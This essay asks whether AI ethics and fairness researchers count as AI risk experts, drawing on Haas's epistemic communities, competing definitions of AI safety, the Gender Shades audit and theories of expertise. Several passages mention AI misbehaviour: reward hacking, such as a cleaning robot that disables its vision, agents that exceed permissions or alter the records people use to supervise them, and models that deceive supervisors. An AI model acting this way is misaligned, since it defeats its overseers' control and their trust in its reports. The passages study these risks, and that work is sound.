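# Whether AI ethics and fairness researchers count as AI risk experts

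## Two research communities and the idea of an epistemic community

Two groups of researchers mainly study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics and fairness researchers study accountability and the harms of AI systems in use, such as bias and labour effects. AI safety researchers work on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, often to prevent catastrophic outcomes. Governments that negotiate over advanced AI consult experts on its risks, and people disagree about whether AI ethics and fairness researchers count as such experts. A narrow boundary for AI risk expertise includes only those who study catastrophic or loss-of-control risks, while a wide boundary includes anyone with research expertise on harms from AI.

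In political science, an epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. A person can therefore be an expert without belonging to an epistemic community, and even a field with many experts may not form one.

### AI ethics and fairness researchers

Research on fairness in AI took shape inside computer science in the 2010s, as employers, lenders and courts began to rely on machine learning, software that derives its rules from example data. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists some of the organisations that appeared in those years. The workshop series FAT ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning) began in December 2014, the Algorithmic Justice League in November 2016 and the AI Now Institute in November 2017. Two academic conferences followed in 2018, the ACM Conference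 on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The ACM is the learned society for computing, and the AAAI is the one for AI.

Researchers in this group typically start with a system already on sale or in use, and ask how it treats different people and who is responsible for its mistakes. Computer scientists often do this through audits. Lawyers, sociologists and philosophers publish at the same conferences.

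One of the best-known audits appeared at the first FAccT. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Existing test sets could say little about dark skin because they contained so little of it. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of another called Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin type of each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The faces then fell into four groups, by sex and by lighter or darker skin, with these error rates:

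| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but more than 60% of each product's errors. A buyer who saw only the last column would miss this and might think the products fit for general use. Image quality could have explained the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. But Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern in South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members of parliament included people of both skin groups. Skin colour by itself does not explain the result either, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on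 any other group. They suggested that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or conventions of dress and hair that the training data under-represented, but this remained a conjecture because none of the companies had said what data it trained on.

### AI safety researchers

AI safety has older and more scattered roots. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace a community back to the early 2000s. Its members drew on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Much of this work took place outside universities. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by Transformer, describes how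 researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, without academia's baggage but perhaps also without some of its strengths.

The subject reached many more people in January 2015, when a conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI. By Belfield's count, more than 8,000 people signed it. OpenAI opened that December, and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI opened in August 2016. AI safety researchers today typically work with machine-learning models in a company, non-profit or university laboratory, and look for ways a model could do something its designers did not intend.

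Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave this work an agenda that ordinary machine-learning researchers could take up. The six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems, and they illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

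- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for an office free of messes, so it switches off its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
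- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

The paper reports no experiments of its own, but it is valuable because it shows why obvious remedies fail. To prevent side effects, the designer might penalise any difference between the office's present state and its state at the start. The robot would then have a reason to resist all change, including changes other people make. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box could cause harm.

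Amodei and colleagues avoided the subject of extinction. They wrote that discussing extreme scenarios can lead to needless speculation, and that accidents are best studied as practical problems of current methods. They listed fairness among several related topics, next to privacy and security, and expected "fruitful intersection" between those topics and their own. The two papers overlap on distributional shift. If a face classifier learned mostly from light-skinned faces, its failure on dark-skinned ones is an example of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition by which AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. *Gender Shades* would be AI safety research under that definition too.

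The two papers differ in method and in where they look for harm. Buolamwini and Gebru measured a failure in commercial products and identified the people it affected. Amodei and colleagues classified failures by technical cause, regardless of who is harmed.

### Haas's definition

The standard account of epistemic communities comes from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Peter Haas, a political scientist, wanted to know how states manage to coordinate their policies on technical matters when their leaders do not understand the matter well enough to know what their own interests are. His answer gave a leading part to networks of professionals who have a recognised command of some subject and can speak with authority on the parts of it that matter for policy. They may come from different disciplines, and they need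 not be natural scientists. What makes a network of this kind an epistemic community is that its members have four things in common:

1. Principled beliefs: shared values that give members a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs: shared views, drawn from their own analysis, about what produces a problem and which actions would change it.
3. Notions of validity: shared criteria for weighing evidence in their field.
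4. A policy enterprise: a common practical aim towards which they direct their knowledge, presumably because they think that people will be better off for it.

The criteria in Haas's third condition are internal to the group. He says that epistemic communities supply consensual knowledge and do not necessarily produce truth, so a group could meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Members may also disagree, often intensely, as long as their disagreements refine a shared set of ideas.

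Haas's explanation of why governments listen to experts begins with uncertainty. Governments want this kind of advice when a state's success depends on what other states choose and when its actions have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. His cases included nuclear arms control and the ozone layer, and advanced AI fits the description at least as well. Drawing on the social theorist Jon Elster, Haas notes that leaders in such situations can at most list what might happen, without assigning probabilities. Even so, they usually stick to their habits until a crisis or shock drives them to look for help. Uncertainty then weakens the usual influence of power, because leaders cannot tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in office. It may also make established procedures unworkable.

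Experts can help states in four ways. They can explain causes and the likely results of different actions, and they can show how issues connect, so that a remedy for one does not make another worse. They can help a state work out its interests, which may mean changing its mind about them. They can also help draft the policy itself. Haas recognizes that politicians may consult experts to justify what they have already decided, or to have someone to blame if it goes badly, but he adds that a group called in for such reasons sometimes steers policy in a direction the politicians never intended. A community's influence lasts longest when its members take up posts in ministries and international secretariats.

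Many groups lobby governments, and Haas separates epistemic communities from the rest by two of his conditions, causal and principled beliefs.

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Members do not share principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

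In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods and a body of knowledge but not values. Keynesians, a school within economics, may be an epistemic community. In the politics of whaling, cetologists (scientists who study whales) differed from both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied against it. Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would behave if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. It is hard to observe whether anyone meets this demanding standard, since people seldom announce that evidence has undermined their beliefs.

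A group's place in the grid affects the kind of claim it has on a government. Saying that AI ethics and fairness researchers share values but no common account of causes puts them with social movements, whose claim is political. Critics could classify AI safety researchers the same way. Haas's advice for settling such questions is laborious. He recommends finding the names that recur on delegation lists, in background reports and in briefings for diplomats, then reconstructing what those people believe from their early publications, testimony, speeches and interviews. He admits that this is easier when members write down equations and models, because an outsider can compare the variables. Neither AI group has an agreed model of how AI harms society, so applying his test to them depends more on reading and judgement.

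### Two answers already in print

Two sets of authors have applied the term to people who work on AI, but they define the group differently. Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used the broader definition. His "AI community" includes researchers, engineers, faculty, graduate students, NGO workers, campaigners and some technology workers more generally. He describes their collective action between 2013 and 2019, when about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons and 3,000 Google employees signed another against their company's work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract. He lists FAT ML, the Algorithmic Justice League and OpenAI together as new groups. Although he worked at a centre for existential risk, he published this account of a single community at AIES, an ethics conference.

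Belfield gives thin evidence for calling the AI community an epistemic community. After citing Haas, he says in one sentence that its members have strongly shared causal beliefs and notions of validity, and common policy projects. He doesn't specify the causal beliefs or mention principled beliefs there, although he later describes a shared culture with strong norms of responsibility. He does report that other scholars doubt whether experts on military AI are cohesive enough to match the scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The joint letters show that people with different concerns could act together, but not that they agreed on what causes harm. Belfield himself also attributes their success to the bargaining power of scarce, highly paid employees. On Haas's grid, campaigners and signatories who want the same outcome for different reasons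 would also be closer to a social movement.

Ahmed and colleagues studied a narrower group. They describe an "AI safety epistemic community" that sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They treat AI ethics researchers and advocates as a parallel community, which people often portray as directly opposed to AI safety, and leave it aside because they aimed to describe AI safety in depth. The omission is therefore not a finding that AI ethics and fairness researchers lack a community, or that they belong to a different one. Ahmed and colleagues also follow a later author, Schopmans, rather than Haas, and Schopmans requires only clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. These cover Haas's first and third conditions, so causal beliefs and policy aims go untested.

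The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a group can meet the looser definition of an epistemic community and fail the stricter one, but they favor different views of who belongs. Meanwhile, policy commentators had begun to treat the safety community as an established political force. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw a sign of its influence in the AI risks section of a roadmap from a US Senate working group.

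### Four possible verdicts

Haas's conditions allow four verdicts on the two groups.

AI ethics and fairness researchers and AI safety researchers may form one epistemic community, as Belfield thought. To do so, they would have to agree on more than the fact that AI can do harm. They would need overlapping accounts of why it does harm, shared standards of evidence and a shared policy aim. They could still disagree about which harms are most urgent, since Haas allows for fierce debate within an epistemic community.

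Alternatively, AI safety researchers may form an epistemic community that does not include AI ethics and fairness researchers. This verdict is the most favourable to the narrow boundary, but it is not enough to establish that boundary. Haas requires members of an epistemic community to have recognised expertise, but he never says that experts must be members. Researchers outside the community could still belong to a discipline that has better evidence on its own questions than the community has.

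The two groups may also be rival epistemic communities, each meeting the four conditions with different content. In a 2005 article on AIDS policy in South Africa, the political scientist Jeremy Youde described something similar, which he called a "counter-epistemic community". He meant a network with its own claims to expertise and its own causal story, to which a government could turn when it did not want the prevailing advice. President Thabo Mbeki's government had turned away from the international consensus on AIDS and towards dissidents who questioned whether HIV causes the disease. The general idea may apply to AI, but the South African case is a poor comparison, because the AIDS dissidents were wrong about a matter that medicine had settled, and no comparable consensus exists on AI. It is also unclear which group would be the "counter" community, since that depends on whose advice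 a given government already follows. Haas's warning does apply to AI, though. He observes that when experts split into contending factions, governments tend to settle the issue more on its political merits than on its technical ones.

Finally, there may be no epistemic community at all. AI researchers might share methods but not values, as economists do, or share a cause but not an account of how harm comes about. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper, calls on NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference, to organise the AI community to seek consensus, which would make little sense if consensus already existed. But a lack of agreement across a whole field is weak evidence against smaller epistemic communities within it. The communities in Haas's cases had relatively few members, and either AI group could resemble the economists in his example,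 who are too large and varied a group to qualify as a whole, although a school within the profession does.

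## Broad and narrow definitions of AI safety

Whether AI safety researchers meet Haas's four conditions depends partly on who counts as an AI safety researcher. Fairness researchers count if AI safety means any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, but most of them do not if it means only research on catastrophes or on losing control of AI. A government decides who counts whenever it draws up a list of "AI safety" advisers, even if it does not intend to.

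### Three definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the broad definition the Safety Conception, and they mean it to cover harms from both the development and use of AI systems. The definition applies to projects rather than people, so the same researcher might do AI safety in one paper and something else in the next. It includes harms of any kind or size, so work on bias, privacy breaches and economic harms counts as AI safety, as does work on terrorism and on AI systems that act on their own.

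They think that many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that researchers in the field often act as if it were false. They describe two tendencies that conflict with it. Under what they call the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. They find this view in mission statements, introductory reading courses and an influential 2021 paper whose definition of machine learning safety research emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks". Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and manages the risk, so research counts only if it uses that discipline's methods.

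*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes a safe system, in the sense common in industry, as one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electrical systems and cars rest on this idea. Systemic injustice, human extinction and harm to users' everyday emotional wellbeing are all later additions to this meaning of "safety", so neither AI ethics and fairness researchers nor those who study extinction can claim the engineers' older sense of the word as their own.

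The table applies the three definitions to six cases. The last column uses the engineers' traditional list of harms.

| Case | Broad: any harm from AI | Catastrophic risk | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring filter that rejects women unfairly | Yes | No | No: discrimination is not on the traditional list |
| A chatbot that encourages self-harm | Yes | No | Yes: injury or death |
| A welfare payment wrongly stopped by software | Yes | No | Doubtful, unless the loss of income damages health |
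| An agent that exceeds its permissions | Yes, if it could do harm | Only if this could grow into a loss of control | Yes, if it could injure people or damage property |
| A model that helps someone make a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes for the harm, though engineers have often treated deliberate attacks as a security matter |
| Job losses from automation | Yes | No, short of a collapse of society | No |

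Only the pathogen gets a yes in every column. The two narrow definitions give different answers for the chatbot, which can kill a user without threatening society. An official who wanted advice on all six cases would need people from outside the two narrow fields. The broad definition gives the same answer in nearly every case, so it is inclusive but doesn't help much in choosing whom to ask about a particular one.

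### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not claim that everyone already uses the word in the broad sense. Their method is conceptual engineering, which means asking what a concept is for and then choosing the version that does the job best. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
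2. The Safety Conception explains what the projects have in common. Philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power has little in common with technical work on detecting unusual inputs, except that both aim to prevent harm.
3. Narrower concepts leave out typical projects. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe, while the philosophical work on power-seeking does not use engineering methods.
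4. A concept broader than the Safety Conception would include projects that do not aim to reduce harm, and nothing would then unify the field.
5. A research community that chose its projects and advisers only for their contribution to reducing harm would reduce more of it than one that ruled some of them out in advance.
6. The Safety Conception is therefore the best concept of AI safety.

To support the third step, they point out that present and future harms can have the same cause. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text developers trained them on. Someone who studies only one of these outputs could miss what research on the other has already shown.

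The fifth step matters most for the question of expertise and is also the easiest to doubt. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a community that judges every project on its merits with two communities that work under a restriction. They assume that the unrestricted community judges well, so it does better almost by definition. But real funders and officials have limited time and often judge badly, and a group that concentrates on one kind of harm may learn more about it than a group that spreads its attention.

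They do offer reasons that don't depend on the thought experiment. Researchers can test ideas more easily on existing systems. Companies could use a narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation of their present products. The Catastrophic Conception also encourages gatekeeping, since two teams could run much the same experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems would count as doing AI safety. The Safety Conception has a milder form of this problem, because it too classifies research by its aim. An engineer who made a model more accurate for commercial reasons might prevent more harm than a safety project and still fall outside the field.

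They therefore conclude that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same venues, that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that political discussion of AI safety should include researchers on both kinds of harm.

### Is it too broad?

A data protection lawyer who studies how to stop chatbots from revealing personal details in their training data is doing AI safety research under the Safety Conception. Suing a company on behalf of people whose details have leaked does not count, because it is not research and it seeks redress for past harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly exclude work on accountability, which they say mainly serves justice, as well as research on legitimate power, on transparency as a value in itself and on how AI might help people flourish.

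Their definition therefore excludes some work, but it awkwardly divides the research at FAccT. It counts an audit that aims to make a product less biased as AI safety, and it may not count a paper on who may legitimately use such a product. A government that invited only AI safety researchers, even in this broad sense, could miss some of the people who study how AI affects society.

Other critics object that the word "safety" covers too much. After the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, complained that governments had stretched it to include "pretty much all values under the sun". People who work on ethics therefore do not all want the broader term. Some distrust the word itself. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, remarked that the US vice-president had won applause for mentioning current harms in a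 speech that still tied policy to "safe AI".

Fearnley and Habli accept that "safety" would stop being useful in practice if it covered everything, but they see an advantage in the broader meaning. In industries such as nuclear power, an operator writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" can refer to many harms, a developer making such a case has to state which ones it has dealt with, and for whom. This benefit depends on regulators requiring that detail, because a company that only has to call its model "safe" gains from the vagueness.

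The broad definition might also blur priorities. If biased loan decisions and engineered pandemics are both safety problems, a committee could split its time evenly between them, although a pandemic could kill millions of people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a common field does not mean equal priority. Work on catastrophes would still get the most support if it would reduce harm the most, but it would no longer get priority automatically. This answers the objection in principle, but the two kinds of work are hard to compare because a committee must weigh well-documented harms against events whose probability nobody knows. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank higher, but they do not make the comparison.

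### The case for a narrow definition

Several people who work on extinction risk want different names for different problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are separate projects. He said it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long focused on existential risk, similarly said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

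Albergotti makes a practical case for a narrow definition by comparing AI safety with the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects that agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He doubts that the people who guard against bioweapons should also decide whether image generators show enough ethnic diversity, because political fights over diversity could then reduce support for the work on weapons. A broad definition could also make progress on safety harder to measure. Fearnley and Habli cite a warning from research that if people conflate safety with other good qualities, companies can present an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

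Together, these points make a strong case for keeping a separate field for catastrophic risk. It would have its own problems and tests suited to them, and it could appeal to politicians who disagree about social questions. A narrow field could still recognize that other harms are serious.

The argument is weaker as support for the narrow boundary around expertise. Yudkowsky himself said that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". If bias is a risk from AI, then someone who studies it well is an expert on an AI risk, whatever the field is called. His argument shows that a specialist in either risk is the wrong person to ask about the other, but not who should advise a government that wants to know about both.

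Yudkowsky also guesses, without giving evidence, that researchers on bias want to broaden the word in order to kill efforts against extinction. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, told Albergotti that the broad definition came first, used by academic researchers and companies' "trust and safety" teams, and that others later tried to narrow it. Albergotti recalls that for most of the previous decade only a small group used the term, mainly for catastrophic risks. The 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues does not quite fit either account, since it was about neither extinction nor fairness.

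The two sides may not need to agree on a definition of safety. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes safety as a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can share without agreeing on its exact meaning. This lets them support the same policy, but Wang's examples suggest they may not notice that they want different things, such as protection from discrimination by ordinary products and protection from mass casualties.

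### What AI safety researchers have studied

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the field as it should be, while a government has to find its experts in the field that exists. They acknowledge the difference, but critics can still say that a better definition does not create a research community. Two literature reviews show how closely the existing field fits the broad definition.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus, up to 1 November 2023, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and words for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones. After reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept the 383 that focused on AI, were motivated by a clear need for safe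 algorithms and offered lessons beyond a single application.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data or distorted images. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its results. The smallest of the eight groups, undesirable behaviour, contained the papers on agents that rewrite their own code or cheat their reward signals, and on extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety has much in common with the older work of making aircraft and power stations safe, and that it should welcome people who are not concerned with existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article in Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh added that a narrow focus could make practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like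 science fiction. Albergotti fears the opposite political cost. Neither of them measures the effect they describe.

The search terms partly explain the result. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, a standard subject in machine learning, although the rule about motives should have removed some of them. The review also left out most preprints and all posts on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the community Ahmed and colleagues describe holds much of its discussion. The review therefore shows that peer-reviewed safety research extends well beyond extinction risk, but not what most people who call themselves AI safety researchers care about.

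"AI Safety for Everyone" is weaker evidence for including fairness researchers than its title suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not search for "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination", so their search would have missed a fairness audit that did not use the words "safe", "robust" or "align". Most of the breadth they found is in engineering topics.

A later study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 on AI safety, this time including preprints. It used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with its own. The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to connect the two fields, while 32 attacked the other field. The label "disengaged" makes the split sound more hostile than it is, because a paper that never mentions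 the other field gets the lowest score for engagement, and most specialised papers in any subject would not mention another field either. Still, if the broad field were already a working community, more of its members would presumably refer to each other.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Another argument for including social researchers applies whether the definition of AI safety is broad or narrow. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They call for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and rules around it, and say that only this approach can limit both the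 current and the potential dangers. In their view, making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy from those who use technology for power and profit.

Lazar and Nelson go further than Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who would admit fairness researchers to the field because bias is a harm. Lazar and Nelson would also want people who understand institutions to work on catastrophic risks, since institutions affect whether a dangerous model does any damage. Stanford Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that Lazar co-organised, lists community advocacy groups among the people much AI safety work overlooks, but doesn't say exactly what their role should be. The claim that "only" a sociotechnical approach will do is hard to prove in an editorial. Technical work can clearly remove some dangers, and the claim that it can't remove all of them is better supported.

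*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) supplies some of the missing cases. It matches real failures to three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with the cleaning robot. For safe exploration, it uses two fatal accidents with cars that partly drove themselves. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the person at the wheel was distracted by a phone. News reports concentrated on the software, which had not recognised a pedestrian away from a crossing. But Uber's managers had a way to check on drivers and rarely used it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other accident, in Florida in 2016, the driver of a Tesla could have taken control but relied too heavily on Autopilot.

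Their example of scalable oversight is a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson system, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from learning from patients' records, so it learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators approved a new drug after results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines in response, but Watson's recommendations stayed the same because there were so few cases. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is a prize competition for which Netflix released its customers' viewing records. Netflix benefited from better recommendations, but its customers lost privacy.

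Raji and Dobbe conclude from these cases that researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory, check their categories against real accidents, and consider other people's needs as well as the designer's intentions. In Arizona and Florida, the safeguard existed but people failed to use it properly, and an agenda about reward functions and training could easily omit this type of failure. However, Raji and Dobbe picked a handful of cases to match categories they already meant to criticise, and their newest references date from 2020. The cases show that such failures happen, but not how common they are or whether they would be typical of today's more autonomous systems.

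Dobbe (2025) makes this a general principle in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report. He thought the report, an assessment by 96 experts, concentrated too much on technical remedies, even though it covered bias and labour markets. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson, which treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. In this view, a single component such as an AI model can be reliable but cannot be safe on its own.

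Dobbe distinguishes the reliability of a model from the safety of the system it is part of. A highly accurate facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm" for failures that developers can foresee, because it may shift responsibility to users who have no way of spotting those failures.

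Dobbe's most ambitious conclusion is that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. The reason is what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has few physical limits, so designers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what it should or should not do. But the contradiction does not quite follow, because if safety belongs to the whole system, a general-purpose model could be part of a safe system, provided that people restrict what it does there. More modestly, Dobbe advises using simpler models where lives are at stake.

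The principle also fits some cases in the table better than others. For the hiring filter and the welfare payment, much depends on who can appeal, who checks the decisions and whether an official can overrule them. Lawyers and social scientists know more about this than people who study models. The model itself matters more when an agent exceeds its permissions. Unlike a weather forecast, which cannot interfere with the pilot's instruments, an agent may be able to change the records or tools that people use to supervise it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent for harms from autonomous agents. To assess that risk, a government would need someone who can test the model's behaviour and someone who knows how the organisation around it works. Dobbe was later an informal reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although that alone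 does not show that its writers accepted his argument.

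## What makes someone an expert on AI risk

A person is an expert on a question if they can answer it, or judge other people's answers, more reliably than an intelligent outsider who has read about the subject. Expertise therefore depends on the question, and someone who can test an AI agent's behaviour may know little about the organisation that uses it. No single body of knowledge covers engineered pathogens, wrongful cuts to welfare payments and agents that evade supervision, so by that standard nobody is an expert on AI risk as a whole.

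People often use credentials, recognition and influence as proxies for expertise, but someone can have any of them without being an expert. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone once met a university's standard, not that they understand discrimination law. Influence means that decision-makers act on someone's advice, perhaps because that person has good contacts or a convenient message. Recognition means that other people regard someone as knowledgeable. A seat on an official panel proves recognition but doesn't establish competence. Haas's definition requires recognition, so it excludes a group that officials have overlooked, however much the group knows.

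### Doing the work and discussing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist knowledge in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as running its experiments or training its models. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently in the practitioners' language without being able to do it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners over a long period. Collins and Evans think reading the published papers is not enough, because papers leave out much of what insiders know, such as which results nobody takes seriously any more.

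Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their physics. He and one of the physicists answered the same technical questions in writing, and other specialists who compared the answers could not reliably pick out the sociologist.

A researcher who measures whether an AI model will deceive its supervisors has contributory expertise on that question, and one who audits face classifiers has contributory expertise on a different question. A lawyer who has worked beside machine-learning engineers for years may have interactional expertise in their field. Governments need both kinds. During a negotiation, an adviser seldom runs experiments and more often has to explain them, notice weak ones and send questions to the right specialist. But governments also need people who can rerun a test when practitioners disagree about a new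 result.

### The argument for excluding fairness researchers

The serious case for the narrow boundary accepts that AI ethics and fairness researchers are experts on something. It denies that they are experts on the risks at issue when governments negotiate over advanced AI:

1. The AI risks that matter most between governments come from highly capable systems.
2. Judging those risks takes technical knowledge of such systems.
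3. Most AI ethics and fairness researchers lack that knowledge.
4. So most of them are not experts on the AI risks that matter most between governments.

The argument has some force. A country can ban a biased hiring filter, but its laws do little against a pathogen that someone abroad designs with a foreign model. Forecasts also support the emphasis on capability. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly.

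Less capable AI systems can also be a concern between governments. The same panel gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes. A fault in power grid software need not involve an advanced model, and people who investigate failures in deployed systems have relevant experience. Ordinary harms cross borders too, and a small country may struggle to make a foreign company fix a biased product without help from others.

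Technical knowledge cannot settle which of these problems deserves a treaty, because that depends partly on what governments value. But if governments have already agreed to negotiate only about limits on the most capable systems, the first premise is true for that negotiation, and opponents of the premise have to dispute the agenda instead.

Technical knowledge alone doesn't settle how large the risk is. No large-scale AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a record of judging one correctly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the technical researchers they surveyed in 2023 as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. Asked how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of beating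 humans at every task, they gave a combined answer of 17 years. Asked instead for the probability that this would happen by given years, they gave answers that implied 34 years.

In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk in general. The estimate varies more than tenfold depending on which group is treated as the experts, and nobody can yet tell which group was closest.

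Supporters of the narrow boundary can reply that nuclear strategists had never seen a war between two nuclear powers either, and governments were right to consult them. Researchers can also test parts of the danger now, such as whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that governments cannot avoid guessing, because every policy on a new technology implicitly assumes something about its future.

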